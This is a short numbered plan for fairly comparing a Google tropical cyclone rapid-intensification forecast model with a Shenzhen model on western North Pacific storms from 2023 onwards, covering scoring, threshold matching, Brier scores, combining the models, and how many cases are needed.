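1. Freeze both models, and use only western North Pacific storms from 2023 onwards that neither version has trained on.
2. Every six hours, record what each model would have given forecasters by the same deadline, using the storm positions and weather data available then. Count a missing forecast as a "no".
3. Use one agency's best track and one definition, 15 m/s in 24 hours, then repeat with another agency's track to see whether the result changes.
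4. Using earlier seasons, set Google's threshold so that it raises about as many alarms as the Shenzhen model. Then compare the hits and false alarms.
5. Convert the Shenzhen votes into probabilities, again using earlier seasons, and compare the two models' Brier scores.
6. Score the first forecast of each burst separately, and do the same for storms in the South China Sea.
7. Enter a combination of the two models, along with an existing tool such as RICN.

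If both models raise the same number of alarms, the one with more hits is better for any user, however they weigh missed bursts against false alarms. If combining their forecasts works clearly better than using either model alone, the Observatory has a reason to run both.

Three seasons with about 60 cases each would give 180, which is enough to detect a gap of roughly ten percentage points in POD if the cases are independent, but somewhat too few if many come from the same typhoons. The test could start with past storms. Google's forecasts for 2026 are public, and if the Observatory has kept the Shenzhen model's output since June, a live comparison for that season needs only the final best tracks.
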